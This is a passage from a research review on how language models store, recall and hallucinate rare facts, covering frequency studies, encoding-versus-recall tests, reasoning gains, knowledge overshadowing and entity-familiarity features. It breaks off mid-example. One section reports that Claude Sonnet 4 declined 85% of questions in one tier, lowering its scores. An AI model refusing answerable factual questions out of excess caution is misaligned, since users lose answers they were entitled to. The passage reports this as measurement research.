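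## Question answering: accuracy, storage and recall

Researchers can't control how often a fact appears in natural text, so they have to count its appearances. Kandpal and colleagues ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to match the names in each document with entries in a database of people, places and things. This took about three weeks and produced an index for counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They then tested BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models whose English training text was in the index, on trivia questions and compared the models' accuracy with the counts.

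BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

To check whether obscure questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues also measured human accuracy on Natural Questions, a dataset in which several raters answer each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They scored each rater against four others and found that accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest related documents in the training data. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend when given the right paragraph, so they are unlikely to have failed on rare questions because the questions were confusing. The human scores don't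 measure how well people remember obscure facts, because the raters were reading.

To test whether relevant documents cause a model to know a fact, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web collection C4, then retrained it without some of those documents. They picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. On the rarest questions the two models barely differed, because the first already got most of them wrong. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models learn common facts from such documents, but for rare facts it shows only that the few relevant documents had helped the first model little.

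Scaling up looked impractical as a way to improve accuracy on rare questions. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling in model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend. Their introduction gives about a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) parameters as the size needed for competitive accuracy, while the section with the calculation gives more than $10^{18}$ for matching people or a strong specialised system. These sizes are thousands to millions of times that of the largest model in the trend, so a small change in slope would greatly change the estimate. The forecast also assumes that later models would be trained as BLOOM was. Adding three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to the prompt improved accuracy at every frequency without enlarging the model, and helped most on rare questions.

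Other tests found the same decline with other measures of rarity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* built the PopQA test by using fixed templates to turn 16 kinds of facts from the database Wikidata into questions, and found that accuracy rises with page views. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divided subjects into a head, torso and tail, from most to least popular, with each group accounting for a third of total popularity. When popularity is measured by votes on the film site IMDb, more than 99.9% of films are in the tail. GPT-4 answered 40.3% of head questions correctly, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions.

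Accuracy falls partly because models become more cautious. Sun and colleagues invited the models to answer "unsure", and GPT-4 gave that answer or none on about 65% of tail questions, against 36% of head questions. Its share of wrong answers was lower on tail questions. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the newer GPT-5.4, measuring a subject's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it. The model produced 47% of the expected facts about popular subjects and 34% for obscure ones, but 69% of what it stated about obscure subjects was right, against 62% for popular ones. DeepSeek V3.2, however, became both less complete and less accurate as subjects grew more obscure.

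All of these tests concern facts about named things. The nearest equivalent for concepts comes from models that link images and text. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth", and 34 models that recognise or generate images. They counted a training example only if the concept appeared in both the picture and its caption. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of this count, so each equal gain required several times as many examples. To check whether common concepts did better because the training set was more likely to contain near-copies of their test images, the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets and trained again. The models got worse overall, but the trend remained.

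### Stored but out of reach

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has it but fails to produce it. Sun and colleagues acknowledged this and used accuracy as an approximation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two cases in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, using only the models' answers.

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of these facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, they give it the article up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and have it finish the sentence. Because a chatbot may reasonably continue the text another way, they also try the same passage with a direct question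 at the end. To test whether the model knows the fact, they remove the passage and ask four questions, two with the bassist as the answer and two with the band, each pair worded once formally and once casually.

Each model answers every question eight times. Let $g(q)$ be the share of its gradable answers to question $q$ that are correct, and let $\mathcal{E}_f$ and $Q_f$ be the two encoding tasks and the four questions for a fact $f$. Then

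$$\text{encodes } f:\ g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in \mathcal{E}_f, \qquad \text{knows } f:\ g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f .$$

The encoding test is lenient because producing a fact in any setting is evidence that the model has stored it. The test of knowing is strict because a model with usable knowledge should be able to answer however someone asks. Calderon and colleagues turn off thinking for the encoding test, because a model that can generate intermediate text before it answers might work the answer out instead of remembering it. They test knowing both with and without thinking.

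The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Smaller models more often had not encoded a fact at all. In the Gemma 3 family of open models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

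Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the 20% of pages with the fewest views and the 20% with the most. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Multiplying these rates shows that it could directly recall about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, this 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about three points.

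The scoring rule probably accounts for some of this contrast. A hypothetical model might have the same chance $p$ of passing any test about a fact, with or without the passage, and independent results across tests. It would count as encoding a fact with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ and as knowing it with probability $p^4$. These probabilities are 99.8% and 81% for popular facts with $p = 0.95$, and 98.6% and 60% for rare facts with $p = 0.88$. A difference of seven points in $p$ therefore produces a gap of about one point in encoding and 21 points in recall, even though the model has no special difficulty with recall. Real results for the same fact must be correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but the lenient test for encoding would still show less of a difference than the strict test for recall.

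Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies with fixed wording provide independent evidence that a model can store a fact it can't use. *LUMOS* (2026) tested models on entities that appear exactly once in the training text. When models chose from four options, accuracy was 53.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 68.2% for one with 32 billion, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The models could not reliably produce the same facts unaided. But recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, and a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options without remembering the fact. A second comparison gives stronger evidence of storage. In the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, internal activations contained more of the right information than the answers did, but only for entities that had appeared in training.

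The direction of a question also affects recall. Among facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it could name the item that appeared later in the article when given the earlier one 82.9% of the time, but could do the reverse only 74% of the time. With four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in a form that works in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one of them. The result doesn't fully settle the matter, because a model may be able to pick out an answer using an association too faint to generate it.

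A name in the question seems to be an especially important cue. *ShadowBench* (2026) compared questions that name an entity with questions that hide the name. For little-known entities from entertainment, hiding the name lowered accuracy by 20.6% for GPT-5.4 and 16.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest drop for each model. Smaller models lost less, mainly because they knew so little about these entities to begin with. Without the name, a model also has to work out what the question is about, so failure to recall the fact can't explain the whole drop.

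Ideally, a test would add one small cue and control for the chance that the cue gives the answer away. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes such a test, which gives the model only the first token of the right answer and compares its completion with those it produces after wrong first tokens that were equally likely beforehand.

### What thinking adds

Thinking before answering helped most with the facts that were hardest to recall. It allowed Gemini-3-Pro to recall another 20.1% of the rare facts it had encoded and another 11.3% of the popular ones, which narrowed the gap in recall between them from about 21 points to 12.5. By thinking, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro still could not recall 11–12% of all the facts.

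This is surprising, because remembering who played bass in a band requires no chain of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@$k$ for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. With reasoning on, the models produced correct answers that they almost never gave without it, even in 100 attempts.

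Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, whatever the text contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler template questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode doesn't fully explain the effect. The meaningless text never worked as well as real reasoning, and on SimpleQA-Verified it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens.

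The rest of the improvement from reasoning comes largely from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the others as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash named the wrong person when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly answered Birendra after listing the kings in order, and also when given the list without the tenth. Counting along the list may have helped as much as any association between the names.

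This kind of help depends on the related facts being right. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts that contained only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false statement. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Difficult questions produce more false statements and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained in comparisons between attempts at the same question. For a very obscure subject, the related facts are often obscure too, so the model has fewer reliable ones to start from.

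A model can raise its pass@$k$ score by making more varied guesses, since only one has to be right. Calderon and colleagues tested for this by measuring how consistently models were right over eight attempts. Models trained to think became more consistent, which varied guessing can't explain. Most of the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time. Specific training therefore seems to matter. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning on recall questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve it.

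### Facts that only large models know

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the number of parameters matters a great deal to how well a model answers questions about obscure facts. It would matter little if recall were the only obstacle and the model had learned to search its memory well. The questions cover facts such as the year someone founded a museum, or the research field of a little-known computer scientist together with one example of that person's work. Li chose facts that are "incompressible", meaning that a model can't work them out from other facts and so has to store them.

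Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity according to which of six reference models could answer them. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if a model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 32 billion does not. No reference model could answer the questions in the seventh tier. Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

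That fit partly reflects how the questions were chosen, since picking ones that larger models answer and smaller ones miss guarantees some relation between accuracy and size. But BLOOM's accuracy also rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size on rare questions that were not chosen by comparing larger and smaller models. Calderon and colleagues also found that larger Gemma models had encoded far more facts than smaller ones.

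This problem affects another of Li's results less. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain of 0.13 points a month was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On graduate-level science questions, however, models of a fixed size improved by about two points a month. Better training methods have evidently made small models better at reasoning without helping them answer more questions about obscure facts.

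Li used these results to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, but those estimates have not held up. Li produced the first version in about four days with the help of AI agents. Two researchers reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper. They also flagged 131 questions, about 9% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models, then changed the scoring, removed 89 questions and replaced the single estimates with ranges. The range for GPT-5.5 is now 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. All of the checks still showed the rise with size and the lack of improvement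 over time.

Li also found that a subject's fame is an imperfect guide to which facts models are most likely to know. For entities with articles in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name in about 30% of cases and the right founding year in 26%. For those with articles in 16 or more, they gave the right name in 73% of cases but the right year in only 47%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give its opening year. Models did unusually well on the founding years of academic journals and unusually badly on those of towns. Li suggests that text about journals is full of publication dates, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its own article.

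### How far the findings conflict

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Li's results suggest that models run out of room for rare facts and that only more parameters will help. Both conclusions are plausible for the facts tested, because the studies use different definitions of "rare" and "knowing".

| Study | What counts as rare | What the model must do | Result for rare facts |
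|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | About ten documents mention both subject and answer | Answer one question | BLOOM-176B: about 25% correct |
| Sun and colleagues | Least popular subjects, with a third of total popularity | Answer one question or say "unsure" | GPT-4: 19.0% correct |
| Calderon and colleagues | Lowest fifth of Wikipedia pages by views | Complete a passage, then pass four questions without it | Gemini-3-Pro: 94.5% encoded, 63.3% of those recalled |
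| *LUMOS* | Entity appears once in the training text | Choose from four options | 53.6% to 68.2% correct |
| Li | No reference model answers correctly | Answer one question | Strongest models: about 22–28% correct |

The facts differ most in how obscure they are. Even the least-viewed pages in WikiProfile are from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training. Calderon and colleagues also checked every question using a model with web search and discarded a fact if the search found more than one answer or showed that the question was unclear. This probably removed many poorly documented facts. They describe the remaining facts as relatively prominent and warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere. Li's hardest tier includes questions about researchers whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. A model could store nearly every fact in WikiProfile and still lack most facts about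 such researchers.

Page views add to the uncertainty. Mozafari and colleagues found that, among the rarest entities, page views are almost unrelated to the number of mentions in training text. The least-viewed pages must therefore include some facts that appeared often in training text. Calderon and colleagues expect that counting mentions directly would strengthen their trends. A direct count might widen the recall gap, but it could also reveal a larger encoding gap, if the facts that appeared least often are the ones models failed to store.

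The tests also measure different things. Li gives each model one attempt at one question, so a wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the fact or that it couldn't recall it. Larger models could likewise be more accurate because they store more facts or because they recall them better. Calderon and colleagues can distinguish failures of storage from failures of recall, but their test for storage uses a passage that leads up to the answer, which is a very strong hint. A correct answer shows that the model can complete a familiar text, but it doesn't establish that the model has knowledge it can use.

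The most direct comparison is between models with and without thinking, which should help with facts that a model has stored and do little for those it hasn't. Li compared 30 such pairs and found an average gain of only 2.3 points. The gain was largest in the third and fourth tiers and absent in the seventh. This is consistent with models recalling common facts directly, recalling moderately rare ones better with thinking, and not having stored the rarest. If so, the gains that Calderon and colleagues found for rare Wikipedia facts would belong in the middle of Li's scale.

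The effect of thinking varied widely between models. It raised the overall score of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 17.3 points. In the sixth tier, the model's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 46.4%, so it could produce many very obscure facts that it didn't give when answering directly. At the other extreme, thinking lowered the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 11 points, which Li attributes largely to more frequent refusals.

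Refusals make it harder to measure knowledge in the tail, because Li's scoring treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier and scored 51.1% overall, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15% and scored 72.6%. It seems unlikely that the newer model had stored so much less knowledge. Increasing caution could also hide an improvement in recall among open models of the same size, although Li's controls for thinking and for model design didn't reveal one. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and Claude Fable 5 80.5%, but differences in caution make these figures hard to compare.

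Answer keys also become less reliable in the tail. When Li corrected the answers to five questions in the hardest tier, all of them moved down to the fifth tier, because models had been answering them correctly all along. Other questions have no single right answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that sources often give different accounts of little-known facts, while most tests accept only one. A model that has learned a different account from the one in the key will be marked wrong, as if it had never learned the fact.

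The disagreement is largest over facts as obscure as those in Li's seventh tier, where a low score could still be due to poor recall. The encoding test could help settle it, but for each question researchers would need a document from the model's training data that states the answer. If a model can complete the document but can't answer the question, it has stored the fact. If it fails at both, there is no sign of the fact even on this lenient test, and a larger model is more likely to help than a better prompt.

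## What models say when they are wrong about rare things

When a model gets a minor basketball player's birthplace wrong, it may name a random city, a big city where many players come from, or the same wrong city as other models. Errors caused by noise should be scattered, while errors caused by a pull towards more common related concepts or by a different abstraction should be shared across models. With a pull, the wrong answers should also resemble right answers to more common questions.

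Asking one model the same question repeatedly can't show whether its errors are noise. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all match the model's usual wrong answer. Such an error can still be noise, because an accident of training stays in the weights and affects every answer. Looking at what the wrong answers are and comparing them between models is more informative.

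### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a pull toward the common answer by training models on groups of statements that share many words but have different answers. In one group, the same question about location is asked about six invented events, and the answer is Dubai for five and Istanbul for the sixth. A model that answers "Dubai" every time is following the common pattern and ignoring the details of the event. Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing. The training statements are consistent with each other, so misinformation in the data can't explain the error.

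Their main experiments used random strings of tokens and models trained from scratch. Each pair of sets had $m$ statements with the common answer and $n$ with the rare one, and the ratio $P = m/n$ ranged from 2 to 100. They measured overshadowing as

$$R = \frac{\Pr[\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare question}]}{\Pr[\text{common answer} \mid \text{common question}]},$$

where the denominator allows for how well the model learned the common statements. This rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

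$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the slope and $P_c$ is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. For example, with base-10 logarithms, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $P_c = 0.5$, five Dubai statements for each Istanbul one give $R = 0.3 \log 10 = 0.3$. If the model answers 95% of the Dubai questions correctly, it will also answer "Dubai" to about 29% of the Istanbul questions. With 50 Dubai statements for each Istanbul one, $R$ is 0.6 and the share of such errors is 57%. Reducing that share to 29% would take ten times as many Istanbul statements. The line can't continue forever, since with these values $R$ would pass 1 at a ratio of about 1,080.

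Overshadowing also increased when the words that distinguish the rare question made up a smaller share of it. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un", and "singer" is the only word in the prompt that rules him out. Larger models showed more overshadowing, which is surprising because Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, since the largest models had the most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise more strongly from the common pattern. But the larger models in their comparison also came from several families, so size may not be the only cause.

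When the team fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, the same lines predicted error rates fairly well, with an average relative error of 8%. In ordinary use, DeepSeek-V3 credited Kaplan with a paper by Yi Tay and others that has "Scaling Laws" in its title, apparently because Kaplan wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

The formula depends on the ratio between the two facts' frequencies, not on how often either one appears. A fact with a million mentions can overshadow one with 10,000, as Zhang and colleagues also point out. Overshadowing therefore also happens outside the long tail, although a rare fact is more likely to have a much more common neighbour.

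### Are wrong answers better known than right ones?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for this pull toward popular answers in questions about film directors, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a person or place. About 40–70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the type of question, were more popular than the right ones. About 20–40% of its wrong answers appeared with the subject of the question in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did. For example, a model may name a film's producer instead of its director.

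The ranges hide large differences between the three types of question. The popularity figures below cover only the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

| Question | Accuracy | Median popularity of the right answer | Median popularity of the answer given | Distinct answers as a share of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 94% | 21 | 5 | 79% |
| Who performed this song? | 72% | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
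| Where was this player born? | 35% | 75 | 186 | 13% |

The wrong directors were typically much more obscure than the right ones, while the wrong birthplaces were much better known and often repeated. GPT-3.5's 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different cities.

Ni and colleagues don't compare these figures with what chance would produce. A model that answered each question with the right answer to another question, chosen at random, would give an answer more popular than the right one about half the time. This would happen somewhat more often on the questions that models miss, because the right answers to those questions tend to be less popular than average. Across five open models, the wrong answer was more popular in 44–64% of cases for films and songs, which is close to that baseline, and in 69–79% of cases for birthplaces. The evidence that models favour popular answers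 is therefore weak for films and songs and fairly strong for birthplaces, where the models were also least accurate. A big city is a sensible guess when a model has no information about a player, since more players come from big cities.

A model can also choose the wrong person even when it knows the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fit both except for one decisive fact. In the version that gave only the scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. Models often made these errors even though they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues argue that associations common in training text can override the decisive fact. For example, a model might pick Einstein over Fermi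 as the physicist who did not formulate special relativity, because text about relativity mentions Einstein so often. The error rates fit this explanation, but they don't by themselves show that models chose the wrong scientist because that scientist was more common in training text.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested the effect of fame more directly by changing the popularity of the wrong options while keeping each question and its right answer the same. Accuracy varied widely. In one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less-viewed Marie de' Medici. Because only the wrong options changed, the test is better evidence that models favor famous names than the popularity of freely given answers is. The effect may not extend to free answers, however, because a model with no list of options has to produce the famous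 name itself.

The strength of the pull may depend partly on how much a model has learned about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama-3-8B's errors by whether they drew on the model's associations with the subject, and compared subjects by their Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed subjects, 5% of answers were right, 1% were errors based on such associations, and 94% were errors unconnected to them. For the most-viewed subjects, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. The model's errors about rare subjects therefore seldom came from confusing one fact about the subject with another.

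A model asked for a birthplace can ignore the name and still give a typical answer, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done for basketball players. Other errors require some knowledge of the subject. *FactNet* (2026) classified wrong answers from several models and found that 34% came from confusing related or similarly named entities. Another 28% gave the wrong date, such as a person's date of death instead of birth. A model that makes this kind of date error has usually learned something about the person. *FactNet* doesn't sort these errors by how rare the subject is, but the results for Llama-3-8B suggest that such mix-ups should be more common for well-known subjects.

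When a model gives a wrong answer, it often ranks the right one well below its top few choices. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how highly models ranked the first token of the right answer when they gave confident wrong answers to PopQA questions. The median rank was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B, and the token fell outside the top 100 in about 35% of cases for Mistral-7B and 19% for Qwen-8B. These ranks are far better than chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but they are only weak evidence that the model had learned the particular fact, because a question that asks for a city makes all city names more likely.

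### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer when it detects that a name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of unfamiliarity inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using existing sparse autoencoders for every layer. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

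For each latent, they calculated how much more often it was active on unknown entities than on known ones:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities in that group on which the latent is active. A latent active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To avoid picking a latent that only detects unfamiliar films, for example, they judged each one by its lowest score across the four types of entity. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. The latent with the best remaining score became their "unknown entity" latent, and the same procedure with the signs reversed gave a "known entity" latent. The best latents were in the middle layers.

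The unknown latent responds to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and an imaginary Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". A separate feature for any of these names would be no use to Gemma. Each unfamiliar name is rare, but unfamiliar names as a group are very common in text, so a model has many chances to learn to detect them.

To test whether Gemma uses the signal, the team steered the chat version of the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to its activations while it read a question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown latent made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model refuse to answer almost every time. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the unknown latent's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Steering with the known latent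 reduced them only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it didn't know. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added directions were also about twice as large as the activations, so the experiments show more about what the signal can do at an extreme setting than about what it normally does.

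The unknown latent affects recall as well as refusal. Later in the network, components called attention heads copy facts from the tokens of a name to the place where the model produces its answer. Steering with the unknown latent made these heads attend less to the name, even for entities the model had learned about. This suggests one reason a model might fail to recall a rare fact it has stored. If the unknown latent is active on the name, the heads that would retrieve the fact may attend too little to the name.

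In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. In a chat, latents that promote an "I can't answer" response are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it responds that it can't find such a person. When the researchers activated the latents for familiar names during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

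The mechanism can fail when a model knows a name but not the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the latents for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. It also declined when asked about a less well-known researcher. Models may therefore be especially likely to invent answers about moderately famous subjects, because the name is familiar enough to prevent a refusal but the model hasn't learned the fact. The guess is then likely to be something famous in the same field. This account is incomplete, because activating the latents for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the experiments needed changes much stronger than the latents' normal activity.

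### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The most direct test for noise is to train the same model several times from different seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five runs of each of several Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured how much the runs differed in the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens. The runs ended up fairly similar where the actual next token was frequent, but where it was infrequent they ended up further apart than before training, when every model gave nearly the same probability to every token.

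This result does separate rare items from common ones and suggests that chance has more influence on what a model learns about rare ones. But the items are tokens, not facts or concepts, and rare words often appear where many continuations are reasonable. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the larger ones became more consistent as training went on.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reported that models from different companies agree on wrong answers surprisingly often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten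 options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that one of the three wrong options attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% and 10%. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities will agree with probability

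$$0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.60,$$

which is the rate that Kim and colleagues observed. One tempting option per question is therefore enough to explain the agreement. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase it, especially among accurate models, which would choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong together.

Agreement can be even higher in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Colombian law is probably less common in training text than the subjects of most general tests. But neither the benchmark nor Kim and colleagues measure how often their topics appear there, so we can't tell from these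 results whether models agree more on rare things or on common ones.

Invented concepts are the extreme case of rare ones. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and mark one option as correct. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in a made-up religion. Other models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure rose to 86% when the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model didn't see that paragraph.

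The questions contained some clues, such as the marked option often being the longest, but always choosing the longest would not have produced such high scores. Three researchers who tried to guess the answers did much worse than the models. Models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or barely above chance. Recent small models did well even without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so Zhou and colleagues suspect that shared pretraining data is the cause.

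The models could not have learned anything about these concepts, so their agreement must come from having learned similar patterns in how such questions are written and which answers sound plausible. The same patterns could produce shared errors about a real but obscure mineral, even if none of the models had a stable concept of it.

If separately trained models give the same wrong answers more often than chance, their mistakes can't come only from the randomness of each training run. But noise in the training data can also produce shared errors. Suppose only three web pages describe a mineral, and all of them copy the same mistake about its colour. Every model trained on those pages could learn the wrong colour without forming a different abstraction or confusing the mineral with more common ones. Training on a different text collection may not prevent this, since Kandpal and colleagues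 found that such collections cover much the same facts.

To separate these causes, researchers could train models on different pages about the same rare items. If the models still made the same error, it probably wouldn't come from a copied mistake, though it could still reflect a pull, which should weaken as the models saw more examples. A simpler test, using existing models, would be to sort questions by how often their facts appear in training text and measure how often models agree on wrong answers at each frequency. Questions about invented things would provide a baseline. If models agreed no more often about rare real things than about invented ones, their shared errors would be evidence only of how they guess.

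## Probing activations: how frequency shapes the form of a representation

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of what it has stored, so researchers also examine its activations. They can test whether a simple calculation recovers a fact from the activations, and measure how far training has moved the numbers that represent a word from their random starting values. Both results vary with how often the fact or word appears in the training text.

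### One matrix for a whole relation

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers build up activations at the end of the name that contain facts about Davis. Later layers turn these into the activations from which the model predicts "trumpet". Call the earlier list of numbers $\mathbf{s}$, for the subject, and the later one $\mathbf{o}$, for the object. The calculation between them is complicated and non-linear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one matrix and one offset could stand in for it for every musician:

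$$\mathbf{o} \approx \beta W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}.$$

For each of eight musicians, they calculate how much each number in $\mathbf{o}$ would change if each number in $\mathbf{s}$ changed slightly. $W$ is the average of the eight resulting tables of slopes, $\mathbf{b}$ is the average of what the slopes leave unexplained, and $\beta$ is a constant that corrects for slopes that are too shallow. $W$ comes from the model's own calculations, without separate training in which it could learn the answers.

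Two scores measure how well this works. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the linear map and the full model give the same top answer. Causality measures whether reversing the map gives an edit that changes the model's answer. To make the model treat Davis as a guitarist, the researchers take the object activations $\mathbf{o}'$ of a musician who plays the guitar, such as Cat Stevens, and calculate

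$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{-1}(\mathbf{o}'-\mathbf{o}).$$

They add $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ to Davis's activations, run the rest of the model, and count a success if it answers "guitar".

A made-up example with two numbers per list shows the steps. Let the two numbers in $\mathbf{o}$ be scores for "trumpet" and "guitar", and let

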